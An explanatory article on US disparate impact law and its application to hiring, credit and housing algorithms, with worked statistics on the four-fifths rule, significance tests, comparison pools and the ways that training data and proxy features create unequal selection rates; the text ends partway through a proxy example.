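# Disparate impact law and data-driven decision systems

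## What is a disparate impact claim?

Disparate impact is a theory of liability in United States anti-discrimination law. It applies to rules that are neutral on their face, such as a written test or a minimum height, but exclude one protected group more than another. The law restricts discrimination based on certain traits, such as race, sex or age, and people who share one of these traits form a protected group. Such a rule is unlawful if the employer, landlord or lender cannot justify it, whether or not anyone meant it to exclude. In 1971, the Supreme Court read the theory into the employment title of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The Court narrowed the theory in 1989, and Congress wrote it into the statute in 1991. Lawyers and computer scientists have since applied it to software that scores job applicants, borrowers and tenants.

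Disparate treatment, the more familiar theory, means treating someone worse because of a protected trait, and it generally requires proof of intent. A power station in North Carolina provides an example of both disparate treatment and disparate impact.

### Griggs v. Duke Power

Duke Power's Dan River station had 95 employees, 14 of them Black, when a group of the Black workers sued. According to the Supreme Court's 1971 opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, the plant had five departments, and the company employed Black workers only in the Labor department, where the highest-paid job paid less than the lowest-paid job in the other four. Openly restricting Black workers to that department was disparate treatment.

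The lawsuit challenged the company's diploma and testing requirements for jobs outside its Labor department. Since 1955 the company had required a high school diploma for new hires in every department except Labor. In 1965 it stopped confining Black workers to Labor and made the diploma a condition of transferring out. On 2 July 1965, the day the Act's employment section (Title VII) took effect, it added two aptitude tests for new employees who wanted to work outside Labor. A few months later it let existing employees without a diploma transfer if they passed the Wonderlic Personnel Test, which measures general intelligence, and the Bennett Mechanical Comprehension Test. The passing scores were near the national median for high school graduates, so about half of all graduates would have failed.

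These requirements applied to white and Black workers alike but affected them differently. The Court's figures on this came from outside the plant. The 1960 census showed that 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. In a separate case before the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII, 58% of white candidates and 6% of Black candidates had passed a battery that included the same two tests. Lawyers now compare selection rates, the share of each group's applicants who get the favourable outcome. On these figures, Black applicants would meet the diploma requirement at about 35% of the white rate and pass the tests at about 10% of it. Both are far below 80%, the threshold in the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb the agencies adopted later. Statewide census figures are a crude substitute for data on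 the people who wanted jobs at Dan River, but the appeals court judges had all agreed that white workers did far better on the requirements.

The lower courts had also found that Duke Power adopted the requirements without any discriminatory purpose, and the appeals court considered that decisive. The Supreme Court reversed without dissent. Chief Justice Burger did not dispute the finding on intent, and he noted in the company's favour that it paid two-thirds of the tuition for employees' high school training. But the requirements were still unlawful, because Congress had aimed the Act at "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation". An employer whose requirement excludes Black workers must show that the requirement relates to the job.

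Duke Power had little evidence that its diploma and test requirements related to the job. A vice president testified that the company expected them to improve the workforce in general, but nobody had studied whether they predicted performance. White employees hired without diplomas before the rule took effect continued to do satisfactory work in the departments that now required them. In the sixteen months after July 1965, white employees without diplomas received promotions nearly in proportion to their share of the white workforce. The company also cited a clause in Title VII that permits professionally developed ability tests, but the Court followed the EEOC in reading the clause to cover only job-related tests.

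### Wards Cove and the Civil Rights Act of 1991

*Griggs* put a burden on the employer but did not specify how heavy it was. Lawyers distinguish a burden of production, which a party meets by offering some evidence, from a burden of persuasion, which decides who loses if the judge is not convinced either way. Several later decisions appeared to place both on the employer. The Supreme Court changed that by a vote of five to four in *Wards Cove Packing Co., Inc., et al. v. Atonio et al* (1989).

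The defendants ran salmon canneries in remote parts of Alaska. Filipino and Alaska Native workers filled most of the unskilled jobs on the canning lines. White workers held most of the other jobs, nearly all of which paid more, and the two groups had separate dormitories and mess halls. The plaintiffs' statistics compared the racial make-up of the two sets of jobs. At one cannery, 52% of the line workers were nonwhite, compared with about 17% of new hires for medical jobs and 15% for office jobs. The majority rejected this comparison. Justice White reasoned that employers do not draw accountants or boat captains from the pool of line workers, so the proper benchmark is the qualified population in the relevant labour market, or the qualified applicants. Otherwise, he argued, any employer with one racially imbalanced department would have to defend its hiring everywhere else, and many would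 adopt quotas to avoid the expense.

The majority then gave instructions for the rest of the case, which changed the doctrine more. Plaintiffs had to identify the specific practice that caused the disparity. The employer only had to produce evidence of a business justification, and the plaintiffs then had to persuade the court that the justification failed. The practice had to serve the employer's legitimate goals "in a significant way" but did not have to be essential. Plaintiffs who lost on justification could still win by proposing another practice that had less racial effect and worked equally well, taking its cost into account. Justice Blackmun objected in dissent that practice-by-practice proof would be impossible on facts like these.

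Congress responded two years later with the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which moved the burden of persuasion on justification back to the employer. The Act's stated purposes, which Open Casebook reprints, include codifying "business necessity" and "job related" as the Court had used those terms before *Wards Cove*. The Act did not specify which populations to compare, and it kept the requirement to name a specific practice, as the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel notes in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). Hart (2011), in *From Wards Cove to Ricci*, describes the Act as legislative approval of a doctrine that judges had created. The Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, calls it acquiescence, a distinction that bears on the doctrine's purpose.

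### The three steps

Section 703(k) of the statute, reproduced in the EEOC's *Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964*, now sets the order of proof. Its key verb, "demonstrates", means in Title VII to meet the burdens of both production and persuasion.

1. **The plaintiff demonstrates that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact** on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. This is the prima facie case, the showing a plaintiff must make before the employer has to justify anything. A plaintiff who attacks several practices must prove the effect of each, unless the elements of the decision process "are not capable of separation for analysis", in which case the court may treat the whole process as one practice. An employer can end the case here by demonstrating that the practice does not cause the disparity. Pointing to a racially balanced workforce overall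 is no defence if one test along the way screens out a group.

2. **The employer demonstrates that the practice is job related for the position and consistent with business necessity.** Title VII defines neither phrase, and much of the litigation turns on how strictly a court reads them. *Griggs* demanded a "manifest relationship" to the job. The Office of Legal Counsel now argues that a rational business purpose is enough.

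3. **The plaintiff demonstrates that an alternative practice exists and that the employer refuses to adopt it.** The alternative has to serve the employer's legitimate need with a smaller unequal effect. A plaintiff can therefore win against a practice that does relate to the job.

Congress told courts to assess alternative practices under the law as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before the Court decided *Wards Cove*. Congress seems to have wanted to discard that decision's requirement that an alternative be as effective as the challenged practice, taking cost into account. It may not have succeeded, because Justice O'Connor had already written much the same thing in *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* in 1988, though in a part of the opinion that lacked a majority. The Office of Legal Counsel still quotes the *Wards Cove* version as the rule.

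Under this sequence, *Griggs* ends at step two. The diploma rule and the tests have unequal effects, and the company cannot show that they are related to the work, so there is no need to consider alternatives.

Plaintiffs who prove only disparate impact can recover less than those who prove intentional discrimination. The federal damages provision, as set out in OpenJurist's *Title 42*, allows compensatory and punitive damages for intentional discrimination but expressly excludes practices that are unlawful because of their disparate impact. Plaintiffs in impact cases instead seek back pay and court orders that end the practice or give them the job.

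### Claims outside Title VII

A disparate impact claim must be based on a statute, because the Constitution's equal protection guarantee prohibits only purposeful discrimination, as the Supreme Court held in *Washington v. Davis* (1976). Besides Title VII, the main federal statutes that might support such a claim cover age, housing and credit, and their legal tests differ.

In *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), the Court held that the Age Discrimination in Employment Act allows impact claims, but on narrower terms than Title VII. The employer wins if it proves that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, which is easier than proving business necessity. A plaintiff cannot defeat that defence by showing that a better alternative existed. The 1991 Act amended Title VII but not the age statute's impact rules, so *Wards Cove* still has force in age cases.

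The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, by five votes to four, in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015). The steps resemble those under Title VII. The plaintiff must trace the disparity to a policy of the defendant, the defendant must show that the policy is necessary to a valid interest, and the plaintiff can then offer an alternative. In the majority opinion, Justice Kennedy stressed that courts should test causation strictly at the outset and give defendants room to explain their policies.

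Disparate impact law is least settled in credit. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers unintended effects, and lenders relied on Regulation B, the rule that implements the Act. Under the regulation's traditional effects test, a lender had to show that its practice met a legitimate business need that less unequal means could not reasonably meet as well. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has since cut the regulation back, and two organisations sued over the change in October 2026, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from one of the groups representing them.

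Title VI of the 1964 Act covers anyone who receives federal money, including states, schools and hospitals. Section 601 bans discrimination in funded programmes, and the Supreme Court reads it to ban only intentional discrimination. Section 602 lets federal agencies issue regulations to carry out that ban, and for decades those regulations also forbade methods with a discriminatory effect. Martha Sandoval relied on one such regulation when she challenged Alabama's decision to give its driving licence examination only in English. She won in two lower courts but lost five to four in the Supreme Court in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001).

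Justice Scalia's majority opinion in *Sandoval*, as published by FindLaw, addresses who may sue. Private people can enforce section 601, but that right does not extend to regulations that forbid unintended effects, because those regulations prohibit conduct that section 601 permits. Only Congress can create a private right to sue, and the majority found none in section 602, which is addressed to agencies and gives them their own remedy of cutting off funds after notice and an attempt at voluntary compliance. The Court assumed, without deciding, that the effects regulations were valid. After *Sandoval*, the regulations depended on enforcement by agencies, which have been repealing them. The Justice Department did so in December 2025, followed by Transportation, as reported in Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026), and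 then Education, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

### Two accounts of what the doctrine is for

On one account, disparate impact law exposes hidden intent. Employers rarely admit to discriminating, but if a practice falls heavily on one group, the employer has no good reason for it, and the employer refuses a substitute that would cost nothing, a court may fairly suspect that the employer intended the exclusion. The Office of Legal Counsel defends this account and would confine liability to practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. The Office relies on Justice Scalia, who wrote in a 2009 case that the doctrine might survive as an evidentiary tool to "smoke out" such discrimination. It can also cite *Wards Cove*, where the majority treated an employer's refusal of an equally good alternative as evidence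 of pretext.

The rival account is that the law removes unjustified barriers whatever their cause. Its best support is Burger's statement in *Griggs v. Duke Power Company* (1971; Teaching American History) that Congress aimed to remove "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary barriers to employment". Burger traced the workers' lower scores to the inferior education they had received in segregated schools. Duke Power did not run the schools, but it did harm by letting their effects decide who could shovel coal and who could run a turbine, when the diploma had not been shown to be connected to either job.

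*Griggs* fits poorly with the hidden-intent account, since the employer lost despite a finding that it had no discriminatory purpose. The Office of Legal Counsel replies that the finding was doubtful, because the plant was rigidly segregated and its testing rule began on the day Title VII took effect. That may be right, but the Court did not rest its decision on it. Section 703(k) of the statute is also evidence against the account. It makes one exception, for rules against employing current users of illegal drugs, which are unlawful only if the employer adopts or applies them with intent to discriminate. Congress would have had little reason to write that exception if every impact claim were already about intent. The Office of Legal Counsel's constitutional argument, that the broader reading pushes employers to make decisions by race to avoid being sued, is stronger.

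The two accounts of disparate impact law differ most when no one intended to discriminate. An employer might buy a scoring tool in good faith and later learn that it rejects far more women than men. The employer has little to fear if the law is meant to uncover hidden intent, but must justify using the tool if the law is meant to remove unjustified barriers.

### What a data-driven system is

A data-driven system is software that scores, ranks or sorts people using patterns learned from past data. To build a résumé screener, for example, an employer might supply the résumés of 5,000 people it hired over ten years, each paired with the rating a manager gave that person after twelve months. These records are the training data, and the rating is the target variable, the outcome the software is to predict. The software converts each résumé into input features, such as years of experience, degree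 subject, gaps between jobs and the presence of particular words. A learning procedure then adjusts the weight on each feature until the predictions match the managers' ratings as closely as it can make them, and the resulting formula is the model. The model turns the features of a new résumé into a score, perhaps a predicted rating of 3.4 out of 5. If the employer has set the cutoff at 3.5, this applicant gets no interview. The score and cutoff serve the same purpose as the Wonderlic test and its passing mark at Dan River, but instead of a vice president choosing what to measure, the employer chose the records and the target, and the learning procedure set the weights.

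## How large must a statistical difference be?

Title VII does not specify how large a difference between groups a plaintiff must show at the first step of a disparate impact claim, and the Supreme Court has declined to supply a formula. Lawyers and agencies mostly rely on two measurements: the size of the gap between two groups' selection rates, and how rarely chance alone would produce a gap that large. These measurements often lead to different conclusions, particularly when one piece of software has made very many decisions.

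### Two ways to measure a gap

Suppose a résumé screener passes 180 of 600 men and 88 of 400 women. The men's selection rate, p₁, is 30% and the women's, p₂, is 22%. The selection-rate ratio divides the lower rate by the higher:

ratio = p₂ / p₁ = 0.22 / 0.30 = 0.73

The four-fifths rule, from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, compares this ratio with 0.8. The EEOC, the Departments of Labor and Justice and the Civil Service Commission adopted the Guidelines jointly in 1978. The EEOC now proposes to rescind them, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Under the text codified by the EEOC (2024), federal enforcement agencies generally regard a rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, the Guidelines' term for disparate impact. The screener would have had to pass 96 women to reach a ratio of 0.8.

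The ratio takes no account of how many people applied. The two-proportion z-test does. It starts from the assumption that men and women had the same chance of passing, and estimates that chance from everyone together: p = 268/1,000 = 0.268. Even with equal chances, the two rates would differ somewhat from one batch of applicants to the next. The test divides the observed gap by the typical size of those random differences, their standard deviation:

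z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of men and women who applied. The gap is 0.08 and the standard deviation is 0.0286, so z is about 2.8. If men and women had equal chances, a gap at least this large, in either direction, would occur in about one batch in 200.

Courts took their threshold for z from a jury case, *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977). Rodrigo Partida, convicted in Hidalgo County, Texas, argued that the county kept Mexican Americans off its grand juries. They made up 79.1% of the county's population, so a random draw of the 870 people summoned over eleven years should have included about 688 of them, but only 339 were summoned. The standard deviation is √(870 × 0.791 × 0.209), or about 12, so the shortfall was about 29 standard deviations. Justice Blackmun wrote in a footnote to the opinion that, in large samples, a social scientist would doubt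 that a draw was random if the difference exceeded two or three standard deviations.

Three months later, in *Hazelwood School District v. United States*, the Court applied the same test to teacher hiring. Both cases concerned intentional discrimination, but lower courts have since used the test in disparate impact cases too. "Two or three" is a wide range, since chance produces a gap of at least two standard deviations about one time in 20, and a gap of at least three about one time in 370.

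A high z makes chance an unlikely explanation but does not rule out other explanations. Justice Powell, dissenting in *Castaneda*, was willing to accept that the shortfall was not random, but thought neutral causes explained it better than discrimination did. In a disparate impact case, the plaintiff must still trace the gap to a particular practice.

### When the two tests disagree

The table adds two employers to the one above. The second has a tenth as many applicants as the first, and the third has a hundred times as many.

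| Case | Men selected | Women selected | Ratio | z | Below four-fifths? | Above two standard deviations? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | 180 of 600 | 88 of 400 | 0.73 | 2.8 | Yes | Yes |
| (b) | 18 of 60 | 9 of 40 | 0.75 | 0.83 | Yes | No |
| (c) | 18,000 of 60,000 | 11,600 of 40,000 | 0.97 | 3.4 | No | Yes |

In case (b), one more successful woman would have raised the ratio to 0.83 and satisfied the four-fifths rule. Even if men and women both had a 27% chance of success, the women's rate would fall below four-fifths of the men's in roughly a quarter of batches this size. Roth, Bobko and Switzer (2006) simulated the rule in *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact* and found that it often signalled adverse impact when the underlying groups did not differ.

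Under the Guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 might not count as adverse impact if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant. The agencies may then look at the procedure's results over a longer period or its results elsewhere. In *Moultrie v. Martin* (1982), another jury case, the petitioner wanted the Fourth Circuit to consider only 1977. That year's sample was too small to support even a marginal inference of discrimination, so the court considered all the years from 1971 to 1977.

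But a low z in a small sample does not show that the practice is fair. If the employer in case (b) had selected 6 of the 40 women, half the men's rate, z would still have been only 1.7.

Case (c) has the opposite problem. If the rates stay the same, z grows with the square root of the number of applicants, so a hundred times as many applicants makes z ten times as large. With 1,000 applicants, as in case (a), the gap has to be nearly six percentage points to reach two standard deviations. With 100,000, about 0.6 of a point is enough. A hiring manager rarely makes enough decisions for such a small gap to reach that threshold, but an automated system can score every applicant at every branch for years and record each result. More than 10,000 businesses use Workday's platform to manage job applications, according to *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of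 Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025). At that scale, differences too small to notice in a single office become statistically significant.

Practical significance concerns whether such a gap is large enough to matter. In case (c), if women had passed at the men's rate, 400 more of them would have passed, or one in every hundred who applied. Under the Guidelines, a ratio above 0.8 can still amount to adverse impact if the difference is both statistically and practically significant, but they do not define practical significance.

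Chien and colleagues report that courts generally require both statistical and practical significance. An exception is *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), in which the federal appeals court in Boston considered a challenge to the police department's hair test for drugs. About 1.3% of Black officers and cadets tested positive for cocaine, compared with about 0.3% of white ones. The pass rates were nearly identical, with a ratio of 0.99, but the difference was statistically significant, and the court held that this was enough for a prima facie case.

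Relying on statistical significance alone is harder to sustain as data sets grow. The Office of Legal Counsel complains that nearly every job qualification or hiring process has a disparate impact on one group or another. With 100,000 applicants, that is close to true if significance is the only test. Justifying every such practice would be expensive, so it seems sensible to require a minimum difference in selection rates for large systems. The four-fifths rule sets that minimum crudely. If 400,000 women applied and the male selection rate was 30%, a ratio of 0.81 would satisfy the rule, yet nearly 23,000 fewer women would get an interview than if they were selected at the male rate.

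### The comparison pool

All these calculations depend on whom one counts, which the parties disputed in *Hazelwood*. The school district, in the suburbs of St. Louis, had hired 405 teachers in the two school years after Congress extended Title VII to public employers, and 15 of them were Black. The trial judge compared the racial makeup of the district's teachers with that of its pupils. The appeals court rejected that comparison and used the labour market for teachers instead. The parties then disagreed about whether that market included the city of St. Louis.

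With the city included, 15.4% of the area's teachers were Black, so the expected number of Black hires was about 62, and the district fell short by more than six standard deviations. Without the city, 5.7% were Black, the expected number was 23, and the shortfall was less than two standard deviations. The district argued that the city's schools distorted the market by trying to keep a teaching staff that was half Black. The Supreme Court sent the case back for the trial judge to decide whether to include the city.

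The choice of pool made less difference in *Castaneda*. Chief Justice Burger objected in dissent that the 79.1% figure was based on a population that included ineligible people, such as children and those who could not read English. The majority answered that even if Mexican Americans made up only 65% of the eligible pool, chance would produce such a shortfall less than once in 10⁵⁰ draws.

The right comparison pool depends on the job and the practice. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022) gives the example of firefighters hired from all over New York City to serve Brooklyn. The pool could be the women of the city, where the applicants come from, or the women of Brooklyn, where the firefighters work. The paper notes that some plaintiffs have lost by choosing too broad a population, though courts sometimes accept general population figures.

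The obvious pool for a scoring tool is everyone it scored, and the software usually has that list, but the list can mislead. The Guidelines account for employers that discourage one group from applying and for recruitment drives that bring in unusual candidates. Automated advertising can shape the pool in a similar way. In one case that Chien and colleagues collected, Real Women in Trucking complained that Meta's system targeted job advertisements by sex and age. Women who never see an advertisement do not appear in the scoring tool's records, even if the tool treats applicants evenly.

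When employers share software, an analyst must also decide how many employers or vacancies to count together. A single vacancy may look like case (b), while the vendor's combined records look like case (c). Combining records gives the test more power, but it can also create a gap that doesn't exist in any single vacancy. If women are more likely than men to apply for jobs where few applicants of either sex succeed, their overall selection rate will be lower even if men and women are selected at the same rate for each vacancy.

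### Controls that hide a disparity

The usual remedy for misleading totals is regression, which estimates how large a gap remains between people who are alike in other respects. The variables it holds fixed are called controls. A badly chosen control can remove the disparity that the plaintiff wants to prove.

Suppose a company uses software to recommend promotions among 500 men and 500 women. Of these, 300 men and 100 women hold senior sales posts. The software recommends 40% of the people in those posts and 10% of everyone else, whatever their sex. That gives 140 recommendations for men and 80 for women, so the rate for women is 0.57 times the rate for men, and the difference has a z-score of 4.6. A regression that controls for post shows no gap, because men and women in the same type of post are recommended at the same rate.

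If managers had steered women away from senior sales, controlling for the post would hide the effect of that steering. The control is also wrong if the plaintiffs are challenging the weight that the software gives to the post, because they need to measure the effect of that weight. At Dan River, a comparison limited to workers with diplomas could not have revealed the effect of requiring a diploma. An employer that thinks the post predicts success can argue this at the second step, where it bears the burden of proof, but controlling for the post at the first step would let it avoid making that argument.

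Leaving out a control can mislead too. If an airline requires its pilots to hold a licence and the plaintiffs challenge only its interview score, they should compare applicants who have the licence. Otherwise they would blame the interview for differences in who holds a licence.

Credit decisions raise the same problem. New York's financial regulator investigated complaints that the Apple Card discriminated against women, and Chien and colleagues report that the regulator's regression analysis found no disparate impact. The bank explained the individual decisions by citing factors such as credit score, income and missed payments. A regression that holds credit scores fixed can show whether a lender treats people with the same score alike, but not whether relying on the score disadvantages a group. Tenants who sued the screening company SafeRent objected to its reliance on credit scores, alleging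 that Black and Hispanic applicants were more likely to have low scores because they were more likely to have poor credit histories. The company settled in 2024.

### One stage or the whole process

Most selection processes have several steps, and a later step can offset a disparity from an earlier one. Connecticut considered employees for permanent supervisor jobs in its welfare department only if they passed a written test. Of 48 Black candidates, 26 passed (54%), compared with 206 of 259 white candidates (80%). The ratio of the pass rates was 0.68, and z was about 3.8. The state then chose from those who had passed, promoting 23% of the original Black candidates and 13.5% of the white ones.

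The state argued that this final result, the "bottom line", was a complete defence. The Supreme Court rejected that argument by five votes to four in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). Justice Brennan reasoned that Title VII protects individuals, so the promotion of other Black candidates did not remedy the harm to a Black candidate who lost the chance to compete by failing an unjustified test. Justice Powell argued in dissent that disparate impact is a theory about groups, and that plaintiffs who rely on group figures should have to accept the group's overall result.

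The Guidelines are more lenient than *Teal*. When the whole process has no adverse impact, the agencies will usually not ask the employer to examine or validate each component. This policy guides which cases the agencies pursue and does not bind private plaintiffs. An employer that uses software to cut 10,000 applicants to 500, and then has recruiters balance the final hires, can therefore still be challenged over the first cut.

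### From rule of thumb to fairness metric

Computer scientists wanted a definition they could calculate. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, took theirs from the four-fifths rule. In their notation X is the protected trait, with 1 for the majority group and 0 for the minority, and C is the decision. A data set has disparate impact if

Pr(C = YES | X = 0) / Pr(C = YES | X = 1) ≤ 0.8

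Feldman and colleagues used the selection-rate ratio to ask whether a data set could give rise to disparate impact regardless of the model trained on it. They reasoned that a model that never sees the protected trait can favour one group only if the other features reveal who belongs to it. They measured how well those features predicted group membership using the balanced error rate, which is the average of the two groups' error rates and equals ½ for a coin toss. They proved that disparate impact is possible exactly when the features can predict membership with a balanced error rate of ½ − β/8 or less, where β is the minority group's selection rate.

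Case (a) illustrates this if we treat women as the minority group. If we guess that everyone who passed the screener is a man and everyone who failed is a woman, we will be wrong about 22% of women and 70% of men, an average error rate of 0.46. That is below the threshold of 0.5 − 0.22/8, or about 0.47, so the screener's decisions predict sex accurately enough to produce a ratio below 0.8. Feldman and colleagues also described a way to alter the features so that nobody could guess sex this accurately.

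They acknowledged in a footnote that their definition does not account for statistical significance or any wider pool of candidates. It therefore flags case (b) and clears case (c). They also recognised that an employer can defend a disparity by showing business necessity. Later software packages for testing fairness use the ratio, and Watkins and colleagues object that it is now treated as the whole of disparate impact law.

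They object in part that the metric does not accurately copy the rule. The Guidelines compare each group with whichever group has the highest selection rate, but the metric compares the minority with the majority. Suppose an employer selects 40% of Asian applicants, 30% of white applicants and 25% of Black applicants. The ratio for Black applicants is 0.63 under the Guidelines, well below the 0.8 threshold, but 0.83 under the metric, which therefore shows no disparate impact. The result also depends on which outcome the analyst counts. In the Boston drug tests, the pass rates had a ratio of 0.99, but Black officers and cadets failed at more than four times the white rate.

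A court may weigh the four-fifths ratio as evidence, but neither passing nor failing the rule settles a case. Watkins and colleagues overstate the point when they call the metric irrelevant to a legal finding on the ground that only regulators use the rule, outside court. The Supreme Court noted the 68% ratio and the Guidelines' rule in *Teal*, and Chien and colleagues list the rule and significance tests as the two measures on which courts typically rely. The EEOC, whose *Title VII and AI* (2023) dealt with how existing adverse impact law applies to AI selection tools, has described the rule as "merely a rule of thumb".

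Many other fairness metrics compare error rates instead of selection rates. Suppose 300 of the 600 men and 160 of the 400 women in case (a) would do the job well, and the screener passes 150 of those 300 men and 80 of those 160 women. It misses half of the good candidates in each group, so its false negative rate is the same for men and women. The ratio of their selection rates is still 0.73.

The first step of a disparate impact claim concerns selection rates, because the harm is the lost opportunity. The plaintiff does not have to show that the rejected women would have done well. Error rates become relevant at the second step, as evidence of whether the score predicts performance, which is what validation tests. They are hard to obtain, since an employer never sees how the people it rejected would have performed.

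Error rates matter more directly when the mistake itself is the harm. The Federal Trade Commission alleged that Rite Aid's facial recognition was especially likely to mistake Black, Latino, Asian and female customers for suspected shoplifters. It brought the case under consumer protection law.

### When nobody recorded race

All these tests require knowing which group each person belongs to. The Guidelines tell employers to keep records by sex and by race or ethnic group, and the agencies may infer adverse impact from missing records if a group is also underrepresented in the employer's workforce compared with the labour market. Federal credit law, however, generally stops lenders from asking about race. The main exception is mortgages, where lenders must report data on applicants. Plaintiffs suing Navy Federal Credit Union relied on research that used those reports. Insurers may have no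 records at all. Allstate did not know the race of its policyholders when it settled a claim over its premiums in 2007.

Investigators often fill the gap with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates race from a person's surname and address. It combines two sets of census figures:

P(race | surname, address) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(address | race)

Suppose 70% of people with an applicant's surname are white and 30% are Black, and the applicant lives in a neighbourhood that is home to 1 in every 100,000 white Americans and 6 in every 100,000 Black Americans. Multiplying gives 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for white and 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 for Black, so the estimated probability that the applicant is Black is 1.8/(0.7 + 1.8), or 72%. This method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), assumes that, among people of the same race, surname is unrelated to where they live. Under the Justice Department's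 settlement with Meta over housing advertisements, BISG is the method for measuring whether the company's system reaches racial groups evenly.

Wrong guesses about applicants' race can change the result of a test. Suppose a lender approves 30% of white applicants and 22% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.73. An investigator labels each applicant with the likelier race. Of those labelled Black, 20% are white, and of those labelled white, 10% are Black. If the mistakes are unrelated to creditworthiness, the approval rates will be 23.6% for applicants labelled Black and 29.2% for those labelled white. The ratio rises to 0.81, which satisfies the four-fifths rule.

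When a method estimates applicants' race partly from where they live, its mistakes may not be random, because it is more likely to label Black people as white if they live in mostly white neighbourhoods. If those applicants also have higher incomes and are approved more often, the people labelled Black will have lower incomes on average than Black applicants as a whole, and the estimate can exaggerate the gap in approval rates. An investigator can check for this where some applicants have reported their own race. Even an estimate that is accurate for a whole group gives only a probability for each person, so it is a poor guide to which customers belong in a class action.

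## How do data-driven systems produce unequal effects?

A data-driven system can produce a gap in selection rates without anyone intending it. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016) examines each step of building a model for ways it could disadvantage a protected group. The mechanisms it identifies start with people's decisions about what to predict, which past records to use and which features to include.

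### How choices in building a model create a gap

An employer that wants software to find good applicants must first define "good" as something it can measure. Barocas and Selbst (2015) told the EEOC in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* that reasonable people will disagree about this definition, and that each version may affect protected groups to a different degree. A call centre, for example, could choose length of service or calls resolved per hour as its target variable. If its night shifts are hard to combine with childcare, women may leave sooner than men while resolving just as many calls an hour. Women would then get lower scores if the software predicted length of service, but not if it predicted calls resolved per hour.

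*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) describes how the hiring software company pymetrics scored job applicants. Applicants played online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and planning. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role, chosen by the employer, from those of random people in its database. Applicants therefore scored well if they played like the existing staff, even if other kinds of people would have done the job equally well.

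The labels can also be biased. A label is the value of the target variable for one person in the training data, such as a manager's rating. If managers rate disabled employees lower for the same work, the software will predict lower ratings for similar applicants. The classic case, retold in the online law journal Jotwell's review of the 2016 article, is an admissions program at St George's Hospital, a London medical school. The school based the program on its own past decisions, in which staff had disfavoured women and ethnic minorities. The developer treated those decisions as correct, so the program repeated the pattern.

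Accurate labels do not help much if the records cover too few people from one group. Suppose a company trains a model on 950 younger employees and 50 older ones. A rule based on recent qualifications classifies 90% of the younger employees correctly but only half of the older ones, so it is 88% accurate overall. Another rule is right for 80% of each group. A learning procedure that maximises overall accuracy will select the first rule, although it is no better than chance for older employees. If recruiters had avoided hiring older people, they caused the shortage, and the developer chose to rely on their records.

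Coarse features can have a similar effect even in a balanced sample. Barocas and Selbst give the example of employers that rely on the reputation of an applicant's university, which may reveal little about job skills. Members of some protected groups are less likely to have attended a prestigious university, so employers overlook more of the capable applicants in those groups. The size of the harm depends on the cutoff. Suppose 40% of men and 40% of women would do a job well. The available features divide the men into two halves, with success rates of 70% and 10%, but don't distinguish among the women, who all score 40%. With a cutoff of 50%, half of the men and none of the women pass. With a cutoff of 30%, half of the men and all of the women pass. Vague information about a group therefore hurts its members most when the employer is selective. The employer chooses to rely on that information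 when it decides that a more detailed assessment, such as a work sample, would cost too much.

A feature that predicts the target well can also be a proxy for a protected trait. Evolv, a company that built software to predict which employees would quit, found that the distance between home and work was one of the best predictors. Because American neighbourhoods are racially segregated, that distance can be closely related to race. Evolv removed the feature for that reason, but Barocas and Selbst report that other companies kept it. They see no obvious way to decide how closely a feature must be related to a protected trait before it becomes worrying, or how useful it must be to justify keeping it.

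Finally, an employer could use any of these mechanisms to discriminate on purpose, which Barocas and Selbst call masking. A manager who wants fewer Black employees might insist on including commuting distance because it correlates with race, then present the results as neutral. This is disparate treatment, but Barocas and Selbst consider it a smaller problem than unintentional discrimination because intent is already so hard to prove that a prejudiced employer would gain little from hiding it this way.

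### Why deleting the protected trait is not enough

Deleting race or sex from the data may not prevent unequal effects. Investigators can estimate race from a surname and an address, and a learning procedure can pick up similar patterns even if no one intends it.

Suppose a company employs 500 Black and 500 white people who work equally well. Managers give good ratings to 60% of the white employees and only 40% of the Black employees, regardless of where they live or what they did before. The company removes race from its data and trains a model on postcode and last employer.

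| Postcode | Last employer | Black employees | White employees | Share with good ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East | Warehouse | 280 | 10 | 41% |
| East | Other | 70 | 40 | 47% |
| Centre | Warehouse | 80 | 20 | 44% |
| Centre | Other | 20 | 80 | 56% |
| West | Warehouse | 40 | 70 | 53% |
| West | Other | 10 | 280 | 59% |

If we guess that everyone in the top three rows is Black and everyone in the bottom three is white, we will correctly guess the race of 860 of the 1,000 employees. Tossing a coin for each employee would be correct for 500 on average, so using the two features avoids 72% of the mistakes.

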